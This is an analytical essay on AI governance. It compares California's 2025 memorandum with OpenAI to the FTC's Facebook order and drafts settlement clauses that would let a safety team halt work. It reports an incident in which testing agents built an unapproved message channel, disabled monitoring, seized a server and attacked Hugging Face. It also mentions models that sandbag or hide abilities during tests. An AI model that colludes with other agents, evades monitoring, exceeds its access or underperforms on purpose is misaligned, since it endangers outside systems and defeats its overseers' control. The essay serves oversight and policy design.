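OpenAI did not concede any wrongdoing. In a letter to California's attorney general that May, OpenAI (2025) said it "is and will remain fully compliant" with its legal obligations. It was responding to petitioners who argued, among other things, that the internal affairs doctrine did not prevent California from intervening in a Delaware corporation's governance. The eventual agreement avoided that question because OpenAI consented and wrote the most important term into a Delaware charter, much as Facebook had done.

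Few enforcers will get the same chance to negotiate such terms. No charity controls Google or Meta, so no attorney general supervises their restructurings in this way. The attorneys general also lose most of their leverage once the deal closes, whereas the FTC can seek penalties for as long as its order lasts.

### A contract where Facebook has a court order

The California Department of Justice (2025) signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI's nonprofit on 27 October 2025. Its 28 paragraphs recorded what OpenAI had told the state about the new structure and committed the attorney general not to object. Delaware issued a Statement of No Objection with nearly the same conditions. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Department of Justice, 2025) that the concessions would ensure "safety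 will be prioritized".

| | California memorandum | Facebook order |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongdoing the government alleged | None | Six counts |
| Approval by a judge | No | Yes |
| Court for disputes | San Francisco Superior Court | Federal district court in Washington |
| Penalty for a breach | None specified | Up to $53,088 per violation, and per day if it continues |
| Duration | Until both sides agree in writing to end it | Twenty years, or longer if the government sues over a breach |

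If OpenAI stopped sending safety information to the SSC's chair for 90 days, California would have to sue, prove the breach and ask a judge to order OpenAI to resume. OpenAI would risk contempt only if it then disobeyed that order. Facebook, by contrast, would face a maximum penalty of about $4.8 million at the 2025 rate if it withheld a required briefing from its committee for 90 days and a court treated that as one continuing violation.

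Paragraph 28 reserves all of the attorney general's other rights, so California could also use its general powers over charities. The state's promise not to object to the restructuring depends on OpenAI having supplied accurate information, and a serious lie might let the state challenge the restructuring itself. That would be far too severe a response to an ordinary breach. A fixed daily payment would have given the state an intermediate option.

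The memorandum is between the attorney general and the nonprofit. The PBC, which trains and releases the models, is not clearly a party, although the memorandum defines "OpenAI" to include the nonprofit's subsidiaries. If the PBC violated the terms, it might argue that it had never agreed to them. The state could insist that the nonprofit enforce its own contracts with the PBC, but nearly the same people run both boards. Having the PBC sign the memorandum as well would have been simpler.

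California can also take legal action against the PBC without relying on the memorandum. In November 2026, the California Department of Justice sued over the Hugging Face attack. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the nonprofit and the PBC, and the first page cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not the memorandum.

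Under paragraph 27, the memorandum could last longer than the Facebook order because OpenAI cannot wait for it to expire. The paragraph also avoids a dispute like the one over whether the FTC can rewrite Facebook's terms. But in exchange, California appears to have given up the right to tighten the terms if a model turns out to be more dangerous than expected.

### Directors who may consider only the mission

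Paragraph 8 concerns the PBC's charter, which requires directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security. The rule also covers decisions by members of the SSC.

Part X.D of the Facebook order, by contrast, left the directors' duties to the company and its shareholders unchanged. Suppose delaying a model by a month would cost OpenAI $2 billion and slightly reduce the chance of a serious accident. Directors at an ordinary company would probably defend such a delay as good for the business in the long run. OpenAI's directors don't need that argument, and an investor who sued them over the lost $2 billion ought to lose. This clause is probably the most valuable one in the memorandum for an enforcer worried about models that are legal but dangerous.

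Financial considerations can still influence safety decisions if directors treat them as part of the mission. A director could sincerely argue that OpenAI needs revenue to stay ahead of less careful rivals, or that the nonprofit will spend its share of the profits on curing diseases. At the restructuring, the nonprofit received 26% of the PBC, worth about $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned that this financial stake could bias the SSC towards speed. A drafter could reduce the problem by stating that revenue, including the nonprofit's own, does not count as furthering the mission in a safety decision.

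Paragraph 8 binds directors but not managers. Under OpenAI's published rules, the company's leadership approves or rejects the safeguards for a model. Most of those leaders don't sit on the board, so the paragraph doesn't stop a research executive from considering the launch date.

### Approving a release and halting one

The SSC was much weaker when it began. OpenAI (2024) announced in May of that year that the committee would make recommendations to the full board, and the four directors who led it included the chief executive, Sam Altman. By February 2025 it could delay a release until the company had resolved safety concerns, according to OpenAI's (2025) update on its voluntary commitments. The memorandum therefore turned an existing power to halt releases, which OpenAI had given the committee and could have taken away, into a promise to a state.

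Under paragraph 11, the SSC can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if the company's risk thresholds would allow the release. Suppose OpenAI's tests put a model just below the "High" threshold, but one tester suspects that the model deliberately performed badly. The SSC can halt the release because of that suspicion. Facebook's committee has no comparable power over any product.

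Paragraph 9 adds "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security, which could work very differently from a power to halt. If the SSC had to approve each release, a model couldn't go out until the committee had decided, whereas a power to halt would stop a release only if the directors learned about the danger and acted in time. Paragraph 9 doesn't specify which actions need approval in advance. It refers to a separate contract between the nonprofit and the PBC, and to "current practice" before the restructuring.

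That contract and the September 2024 board resolution that defines the SSC's authority are not public. OpenAI has to give California the contract, so the attorney general should know what it covers. The SSC has the final word on releasing models such as Astra, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. Not For Private Gain complained in September 2026 that OpenAI had not explained how it interprets "safety and security", and asked whether the committee had reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon.

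It is also unclear whether the SSC can stop training or internal use. Paragraph 9 gives it oversight of "model development and deployment", which surely includes training. But paragraph 11 mentions only halting a release, and OpenAI could argue that "up to and including" makes this the most drastic measure available. California could reply that a pause in training is just another safeguard. The July 2026 attack involved models that OpenAI was still testing, so a power that applied only from release would have come too late.

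It is unclear whether OpenAI can change these powers. Under paragraph 11, the SSC "will continue to have" its authority, but the next sentence requires the nonprofit to give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to it. OpenAI could argue that a duty to give notice implies a right to make the change. The clause sets no minimum notice period, so a day might be enough. By contrast, while the order against Facebook lasts, the company may not alter the charter provision that protects its committee. Requiring the attorney general's written consent to changes at OpenAI would have removed the doubt.

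### Who can replace the committee's chair

Paragraph 10 requires the SSC's chair to be a member of the nonprofit's board but not of the PBC's. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, was chair at the time of the restructuring and still is. He can attend all meetings of the PBC's board and its committees. He also receives the information that the PBC's directors regularly get, and anything else they receive about safety and security.

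The chair's right to information, like the briefings at Facebook, depends on what managers report. If managers don't tell the PBC's board about a near miss, paragraph 10 doesn't entitle Kolter to hear about it. Facebook's committee can at least question an outside assessor without managers in the room, but OpenAI's memorandum doesn't require an assessor.

Mark Zuckerberg can use his majority of Meta's votes to replace directors at the annual meeting. OpenAI's investors can't remove Kolter this way, because the nonprofit has no shareholders. However, Not For Private Gain reported that a two-thirds shareholder vote can remove the PBC's directors, though shareholders other than the nonprofit can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share carried one vote and the nonprofit kept its 26%, removing a director without the nonprofit's support would require the votes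 of about nine-tenths of the remaining shares.

Kolter has less protection from his own colleagues. The memorandum names him as chair only at the time of the restructuring and has no rule against replacing him. Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the PBC's board. If they found him too cautious, they could presumably choose another chair, as long as that person stayed off the PBC's board. The attorneys general would not necessarily get advance notice. The Facebook order protects committee members better, because Facebook's board cannot remove one without the nominating committee's recommendation.

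Paragraph 14 required OpenAI to have, within a year, a second director who sat only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI met this deadline about seven weeks early. On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now known, announced that it had appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center. It also put him on the SSC and made him a non-voting observer on the PBC's board, though the memorandum required neither.

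Paragraph 14 refers to a "current" nonprofit director, which is slightly awkward for OpenAI. If that meant someone already on the board in October 2025, an existing director should have left the PBC's board. Delaware's version calls for two directors who serve only on the nonprofit's board, which OpenAI now has. Even the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' assessment of the first year, accepts that the appointment met the requirement. It calls the appointment the bare minimum and suggests that OpenAI timed it for publicity.

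That criticism seems a bit unfair to the choice of director. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, stressing that these estimates were subjective. A company that only wanted a compliant director could have found someone less likely to object. But two of 11 directors cannot win a vote on their own on the nonprofit's board, which chooses the SSC's members.

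### Staff for the nonprofit and reports to the state

Facebook's committee has no staff, budget or lawyers of its own under the order. OpenAI's nonprofit gets more support. Under paragraph 13, the PBC must give it the services and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, including access to employees, research and models. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The PBC can't end the arrangement without the nonprofit's written consent.

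In principle, the SSC could use this right to have 20 engineers test a model before it voted. But the right belongs to the nonprofit as a whole. Paragraph 13 doesn't mention the committee, though a few extra words could have given it the right to decide for itself. The *OpenAI Report Card* overstates the memorandum when it says OpenAI is required to staff the SSC properly. If Kolter wanted 20 engineers and the PBC offered two, he would have to persuade a board on which most members also owe duties to the PBC.

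Paragraph 18 requires senior PBC managers to be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee to be available twice a year. OpenAI must provide timely information about its operations before those meetings. Facebook's chief executive, by contrast, must sign a quarterly certification, which creates a record and a risk of prosecution if he lies. A meeting can be more informative because an official can ask follow-up questions, but it leaves no comparable record to check later. Oddly, the paragraph names the Mission & Strategy Committee but not the SSC, so the state could go a year without hearing from the directors who can halt a release.

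Paragraph 19 requires 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit consents to four kinds of change:

- a change of control of the PBC
- a change to the PBC's mission
- a charter amendment that significantly reduces the nonprofit's special rights, including its sole right to appoint PBC directors
- moving either headquarters out of California

Advance notice is better than Facebook's duty to report structural changes within 14 days, because the state can go to court before the change happens. The state can also hire experts to review the change at the nonprofit's expense. However, the paragraph doesn't give the attorney general a veto, and the experts' budget doesn't cover reviews of a model's safety.

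OpenAI reportedly plans an initial public offering in 2027 or sooner, which could test this clause. If the nonprofit kept its special rights, the sale might not trigger the 21 days' notice, even though thousands of new investors would be pressing for growth. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the SSC's contractual rights would survive the sale. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, critics wrote to Bonta in May 2026 that the board structure lacked sufficient safeguards for independent oversight.

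### The committee's record

The best evidence that the SSC uses its powers is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's restructuring. As quoted by Not For Private Gain, he said the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back.

The SSC's public record is better than that of Meta's privacy committee, which is not publicly known to have stopped anything. Kolter was also under oath, but the quoted answer gives no dates, models or reasons, so both requests may have come before the memorandum. The absence of pushback is hard to interpret without knowing what the SSC requested. The company's compliance would be impressive if the SSC held back a finished model for six weeks while a competitor launched one, but managers would have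 had little reason to argue if it only asked for three more days to read a report.

There is much less evidence about whether the committee has enough staff. Its members are part-time directors. Kolter testified that the nonprofit had made its first full-time hires only a few months before the trial, and the hires whose roles are public work mainly on grants and general operations. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence of staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC. Paragraph 13 allows the PBC to lend staff to the committee, and it may be doing so without announcing it. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing how many staff support the committee.

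Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, also gave testimony at the same trial that supported the critics. When a lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he replied that the PBC does the research and "ensures safety", while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". The question was about research, and a committee can oversee safety without running its own laboratory. But "grantmaking organization" was a strange description of a nonprofit whose committee can overrule the PBC on safety.

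Another drawback of the overlap between the boards is that directors with business ties to OpenAI sit on both. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run Nubank and BNY, which are OpenAI customers. The PBC's board decides for itself whether such a tie compromises a director's independence, much as Facebook's nominating committee does. The tie doesn't prove bias, since a bank that buys OpenAI's models might care as much about their safety as about getting them soon.

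OpenAI has defended the structure in general terms. It called the restructured company "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today", Transformer reported. When the OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano, it said its governance was stronger with people who would challenge prevailing assumptions, and it credited the two attorneys general with improving the framework. OpenAI also said the SSC would oversee its investigation of the July attack. It did not answer CalMatters' request for more information about the safeguards, according to the CalMatters story published by LAist. It also did not answer TechCrunch's question about Kolter's view of its safety practices after the incidents, according to Сизов.

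The PBC's first annual public report on its progress towards the mission could fill some of these gaps. Paragraph 17 requires such reports "at least annually", which suggests that the first was due around the end of October 2026. OpenAI does not appear to have published one by early December. It might argue that the clause sets no date and that a report by the end of the year would comply. A drafter can prevent that argument by setting a due date. The clause also doesn't require the report to mention the SSC, so OpenAI could devote it entirely to the nonprofit's grants.

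Without a report, outsiders have to guess whether OpenAI is complying. Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 commitments in September 2026 and rated OpenAI compliant on five, mostly ones anyone can check, such as the location of the headquarters. It only presumed compliance on another eight, including the SSC's approval right.

### What safety staff gain

The memorandum gives OpenAI's researchers no right to contact the Safety and Security Committee, and it doesn't require the committee to respond if they do. Suppose a researcher discovers on a Friday that a model due for release on Tuesday hides some of its abilities during tests. The researcher can tell a manager or the Safety Advisory Group. If OpenAI's leadership still wants to go ahead, the committee can halt the release, but somebody has to tell its members before Tuesday. OpenAI may have internal channels for reaching the committee, but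 it could close them without breaking the agreement.

Paragraph 13 instead lets the nonprofit call on the PBC's employees, so the SSC could ask the researcher for a private briefing. That would be very useful if the directors knew there was a problem and whom to ask.

The agreements don't protect OpenAI's safety teams. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, recounts a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Either way, the notice clauses would not have required OpenAI to tell the states about disbanding the team, because they cover changes to the board committee's authority and to the corporate structure. OpenAI could cut the staff who supply the SSC's evidence without changing the committee's powers.

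The three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October 2026 addressed their open letter to the SSC, among others. Korbak and colleagues argued that the dismissals directly concerned the bodies that oversee safety, and denied being the source of a press leak. OpenAI alleged a "breach of trust", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The SSC could probably examine the dismissals as part of its oversight of safety practices, but no public term requires it to, and it has no express power to reinstate anyone.

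The agreements still give staff some influence. A manager who wants to ignore a safety team's warning has to consider that the SSC might hear of it and stop the release. The committee's members may not consider the lost revenue when they decide. At Facebook, a privacy reviewer's warning could at most reach a committee with no power over the product. But the power to stop a release at OpenAI belongs to a few part-time directors, and the safety team's influence depends on reaching them in time and persuading them.

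## Drafting a term that gives a safety team the power to halt work

At least ten US states are suing OpenAI, and any of these lawsuits could end in a settlement that changes who makes decisions there. Because a governance term has to fit the claims in the complaint, only some of these settlements could give a safety team the power to halt dangerous tests.

### What the states allege

California's lawsuit is the best fit for such a term. It concerns the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models carried out while the company was testing their hacking skills. According to Not For Private Gain, about 1,200 agents, each a copy of a model working on its own task, found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

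The California Department of Justice sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company tested models it knew were dangerous without adequate safeguards, broke its internal policies, and misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state wants an injunction, civil penalties and abatement, meaning an order to remove the danger. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the risky practices. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified.

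On 14 October, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable so that people would trust it, and that the chatbot then fed users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI answered that it had built strong protections for young users and wanted industry-wide AI policies. The states are asking for changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages. Some also want to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can demonstrate that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

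California's nuisance and unfair competition claims could both support a term that lets a safety team halt tests, because the state alleges that the testing itself endangered the public. Its deception allegations could also support one, since if OpenAI says it tests models under constant oversight, a team that can stop a test makes that statement more likely to be true. The demands for penalties and profits give the state more bargaining power but would not justify a governance term by themselves.

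The eight states' claims could support a narrower term, such as a child-safety team that can halt a new ChatGPT feature for teenagers. They would not support a power over cybersecurity tests, which are unrelated to the harms those states describe. The demand about self-improving models comes closer, but a state would have to allege facts that connect this kind of training to a breach of consumer law, not just ask for the remedy. A judge would also struggle to enforce the demand, because researchers have no agreed way to demonstrate alignment.

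Florida sued OpenAI in June on ten counts, which are listed in The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. The counts for deceptive practices and public nuisance could support an order about how OpenAI makes decisions, while the two negligence and two product liability counts mainly support damages. One such count is enough, because a settlement resolves the whole case. Florida is also suing Sam Altman, who its Attorney General alleges personally directed ChatGPT's safety policies. As a defendant, Altman could accept personal duties in a settlement, as Elon Musk did with the SEC.

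### What attorneys general have already asked for

Forty-two attorneys general wrote to AI companies in December 2025 about chatbots that flattered users or encouraged their delusions, Inside Investigator reported. The attorneys general asked the companies to make named executives responsible for the problem and to allow independent audits, according to a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild (2025). They also asked the companies to "separate revenue optimization from decisions about model safety", as quoted by Gizmodo. Gizmodo pointed out that such letters have no legal force.

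Both requests outline governance terms, but a company could satisfy the first by naming its chief executive. The second doesn't specify who should decide about safety or how to keep revenue from influencing the decision.

The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that 15 states wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. They asked it to protect employees who report harmful conduct and to stop the tests that led to the breach until it could show that the tests were safe. The announcement says OpenAI "released" the experimental model, although OpenAI had only used it internally.

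That mistake lends some support to the objection that regulators know too little about AI to decide when a test should stop. A settlement can avoid much of the problem by leaving the technical judgement to the company's safety team. The regulator would then check simpler facts, such as who made a decision and when.

### Who can halt what

The eight clauses below are the author's illustration, and no regulator or company has proposed them. "The committee" means a board committee of at least three independent directors, which at OpenAI could be the SSC. A "covered model" is any model at least as capable as the developer's best public model on the settlement date, whether or not the developer plans to release it.

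> 1. The safety officer on duty may halt the training, testing or internal use of a covered model for up to 72 hours. The head of safety may confirm that halt, or order a new halt to any of these activities or to a release. A halt that the head of safety confirms or orders lasts until the developer meets the conditions in clause 3. Any halt covers every job that shares a computer system or login with the affected job.

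If the term defined covered models by the computing power used to train them, a fixed threshold would soon miss dangerous models, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. A capability threshold avoids this problem, though capability is harder to measure than computing power. OpenAI already uses a capability threshold. It requires monitoring of the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when the model uses tools in tests or reinforcement learning, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

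The 72 hours give the head of safety time to examine the evidence, even if the alarm comes on a Friday night. A 24-hour limit would make a mistaken halt less disruptive but could run out before anyone senior had reviewed the evidence. The settlement could instead require two officers to agree, which would prevent some false alarms but slow the response to a real one.

> 2. The officer on duty must halt a job within 30 minutes of learning that a model has reached the internet or an outside system without permission, used a login that nobody gave it, exchanged messages with other agents through an unapproved channel, or interfered with monitoring. The only exception is if the officer records evidence that the alert is false.

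Under this clause, an officer who thinks a real event is harmless still has to halt the job. Trusting the officer's judgement instead would avoid many unnecessary stops. Compulsory halts could lead to a lot of lost work. If all 80 incidents in California's complaint had happened in one year, and each had stopped all of OpenAI's research for three days, the company could have lost 240 days of work. Clause 1 reduces the loss by limiting each halt to jobs that share a system or login. A developer could reduce it further by keeping its systems separate, which would also make them more secure.

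### Restarting work and overruling a halt

> 3. A halted job may restart only after the head of safety signs a statement explaining what the model did, how the developer has blocked the method it used, and whether staff saw anything similar in the previous 90 days. The developer must first run the job under full monitoring for 48 hours with no connection to the internet. If a confirmed halt lasts 14 days, the committee must vote on whether to continue it. The halt continues until the committee votes.

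A developer would probably prefer a halt that ends automatically after 14 days. That would protect it from a committee that never votes, but managers could then resume dangerous work just by waiting. A fairer way to protect the developer would be to let the chief executive call a committee meeting within 48 hours.

> 4. Only the committee may overrule the head of safety. A majority must sign written reasons that answer each concern the safety team has raised. The committee may not consider revenue, launch dates or competitors' plans.

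For the developer in the earlier example, whose new model would bring in $5 billion a year, halting the release would cost about $13.7 million a day, or $41 million over 72 hours and $192 million over 14 days. Few chief executives would ignore a cost like that, so the draft gives the decision to directors. A weaker version would let the chief executive overrule the head of safety but require the written reasons to reach the committee and the regulator the same day. That might be acceptable for a small internal test.

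The settlement should also set a daily payment for continuing work that the safety team has halted. A payment of $5 million a day would be far less than the release earned, so this developer might pay it and continue, whereas $25 million a day would remove the profit.

### Telling the regulator

> 5. The developer must notify the attorney general within 24 hours after any employee learns that a model has entered an outside computer system without permission, and within 24 hours after the committee overrules a halt. Every month, it must send the attorney general a list of all halts and all clause 2 events. The attorney general may hire technical experts at the developer's expense, up to $3 million a year.

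The notice has to cover unreleased models. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's reporting rules may not apply to the internal model that carried out most of the attack. A quarterly list would mean less paperwork, but an attorney general might not learn of a serious pattern for three months. Regular reports would reduce disputes like the current one in California, where the state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

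The danger is that employees will stop writing down their concerns because what they write could be cited in a complaint. According to Boone, California's complaint cites OpenAI's own reports that its agents had disabled monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. After reading it, a lawyer may well advise researchers to discuss problems by phone instead of in writing.

Clause 2 partly counters this, because an officer who doesn't halt a job must record why the alert was false. Without that record, the developer is in breach. The settlement could also bar the state from treating an employee's written concern as an admission by the company. The state could still use computer logs to prove the underlying facts.

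### Protecting and staffing the safety team

> 6. The developer needs the committee's approval to dismiss or demote the head of safety or cut their pay. The same applies to anyone who, in the previous 12 months, ordered a halt or reported a clause 2 event. The developer may suspend any of these people for suspected serious misconduct, but the committee must review the suspension within five days.

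Protecting only the head of safety would be simpler but would leave out junior researchers. Twelve months of protection is long enough to cover a yearly pay review. With a three-month limit, a manager could wait for the protection to expire and then punish the employee.

Protection also makes it harder to remove a safety officer who uses the power badly. An officer might repeatedly halt harmless jobs, or might become so friendly with the research team that every alert looks false. The committee can deal with the first problem by removing the officer. The second is harder to notice because no jobs are halted. Each quarter, the attorney general's experts could re-examine 20 randomly chosen alerts that did not lead to a halt. If they disagreed with the officer about ten of them, the committee would have good reason to ask whether the safety team was still independent.

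> 7. At least two safety officers must be on duty at all times, from a trained group of at least 12. They must have access to every alert, log and incident report about covered models. The developer may not run a covered model with access to tools unless monitoring is on. Any employee who sees a clause 2 event must tell an officer on duty within four hours.

Keeping two people on duty around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, or 8.4 people working 40 hours each. A group of 12 leaves room for holidays, illness and training. A minimum set as a share of the research staff, such as 2%, would grow with the company, but the developer could shrink it by changing who counts as a researcher.

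Officers can't read everything that 1,200 agents write, so they would mostly depend on software alerts to know when to look. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR told Congress many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. The officers can still question a monitoring system that never raises an alarm.

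> 8. Within ten days of the end of each quarter, the head of safety and the chief executive must each make reasonable inquiries and then certify a complete list of clause 2 events, halts and decisions to overrule. If they cannot certify that the list is complete, they must explain what is missing.

This certification has no materiality qualifier, because the signers only have to list events. Ten days should be enough for a list that the safety team updates every day. The Facebook order allows 45 days, which would make sense if the executives also had to judge whether the whole safety programme was working.

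### Testing the term on the Hugging Face attack

The dates in the table come mainly from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The answers are the author's judgements about whether each clause would have changed anything at that point.

| Clause | 12 May: first message | Late May: a team notices | 27 June: alert | 4 July: server crash | 7 July: tests resume | 21 July: public disclosure |
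|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Power to halt | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| 2. Compulsory halt | No | Probably | Probably | No | No | No |
| 3. Restart conditions | No | Probably | Probably | No | Probably | No |
| 4. Overruling | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| 5. Notice | No | Perhaps | No | No | No | Slightly |
| 6. Protection | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| 7. Staff and access | Perhaps | Probably | No | No | Probably | No |
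| 8. Certification | No | No | No | No | Perhaps | No |

On 12 May an agent left a note on an internal software server, asking whether other agents had a file it couldn't find. Others found the note and began using the server as a message board. Nobody at OpenAI noticed at first, so the power to halt work would have been useless then. Compulsory monitoring under clause 7 might have caught the activity.

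In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. Clause 7 would have required the team to tell the officer on duty, who would then have had to halt the work. A halt then was probably the best chance to prevent the attack, because in May and June OpenAI was training the model that later did most of the damage. The company found that unauthorized messages between agents became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the model. A halt in July could have stopped the agents but could not have undone that training.

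On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert after detecting agents scanning OpenAI's internal network. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test called ExploitGym and found that agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the test was "not required". They had noticed the problem but misjudged it, so permission to halt the test would not have led them to stop it. Clause 2 would have required them to stop the test because the agents were using an unapproved channel.

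It is unclear whether the on-call staff could have stopped the test themselves. OpenAI writes that they "advised" against it, while Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes them as making the decision. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests the old rules were vague. The independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, doesn't settle the question, because OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026).

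The same alert is a good argument against halts that expire automatically. A 72-hour halt starting on 27 June would have ended on 30 June, and a 14-day halt would have ended on 11 July, the day the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers.

The server crashed late on 4 July because the agents were using it heavily. Investigators took it offline the next day after finding that agents had taken administrator control of it. Since OpenAI was already stopping the activity, a power to halt work would have added little.

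OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The leaders handling the incident had the authority to keep the tests stopped, but they did not understand the importance of the message board that other staff had seen in May and June. Clause 3 would have required them to look for earlier reports. A 90-day search would have found the reports from both months, but a 30-day search would have gone back only to 7 June and missed the one from May.

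The 48-hour trial might have helped even more. The agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July and had built a new message board by that afternoon. In a monitored trial without an internet connection, OpenAI would probably have seen them trying to get online. The company's own estimate supports this, since it believes its current monitoring, which was not running on those tests, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

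OpenAI then failed to notice the attack until almost a week after it ended. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked the next day whether the breach had affected its data. On 20 July OpenAI connected its own agents to the attack and told Hugging Face, and it told the public the next day. Under clause 5, the attorney general would have heard about a day earlier at most. In late May, agents had used other people's exposed logins to create a repository on Hugging Face. The clause could have made a bigger difference then, if the staff who saw the internet access had discovered what the agents did with it.

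The remaining clauses would have done little. Nobody ordered a halt, so there was no order to overrule, and there is no public evidence that fear of dismissal kept anyone quiet. The certification for April to June would have been due on 10 July, one day before the breach. Someone preparing it might have put the May and June reports together in time, but a regulator shouldn't count on that.

The term's success in this test is weak evidence that it would work next time, because the author wrote clause 2 knowing how the attack happened. The main reason to keep the general power in clause 1 is that the next dangerous event may not be on the list, even though that power would have changed nothing in this test.

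### The developers' best case

A developer could argue that this history is a poor reason to give a safety team court-backed authority. Nobody is known to have overruled a safety team before the attack. The failures were mostly technical or failures to pass on information. OpenAI has since worked to fix them by expanding its monitoring, isolating its test systems and introducing the 30-minute rule for severe alerts. It also paused some training at what it calls "significant cost" and published a detailed account of its mistakes.

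Technical changes may also improve safety more than decision rights do. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. Hacking tests are a safety measure because they help a developer choose safeguards before release, and a halt delays what the developer learns from them. A settlement that writes today's methods into a court order could prevent the company from adopting better ones.

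Much of this is right, and the table partly supports it, since the power to halt work would have changed nothing without the term's compulsory parts. But OpenAI's new rules are voluntary, and the slow response to the alert on 20 September suggests staff may not always follow them. A court-backed rule would give the company a stronger reason to meet its own deadline. To avoid locking the company into particular technical methods, the settlement could let it change its monitoring tools whenever the attorney general's experts agree the new ones are at least as good.

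The developer's other argument is that its rivals would not be bound by the term. Not For Private Gain says models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, though it considers OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious. If only OpenAI had to stop after such events, a less careful company might overtake it, and the public could end up less safe.

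That risk would be serious if halts lasted for months, but it is much smaller for halts of a few days that affect only some jobs. Even a 14-day halt would be no longer than OpenAI's voluntary pause in August. The settlement could also last five years instead of twenty, and end sooner if a law imposed equivalent duties on every large developer. OpenAI says it wants industry-wide rules, and the chance to end the settlement early would give it a reason to support such a law.
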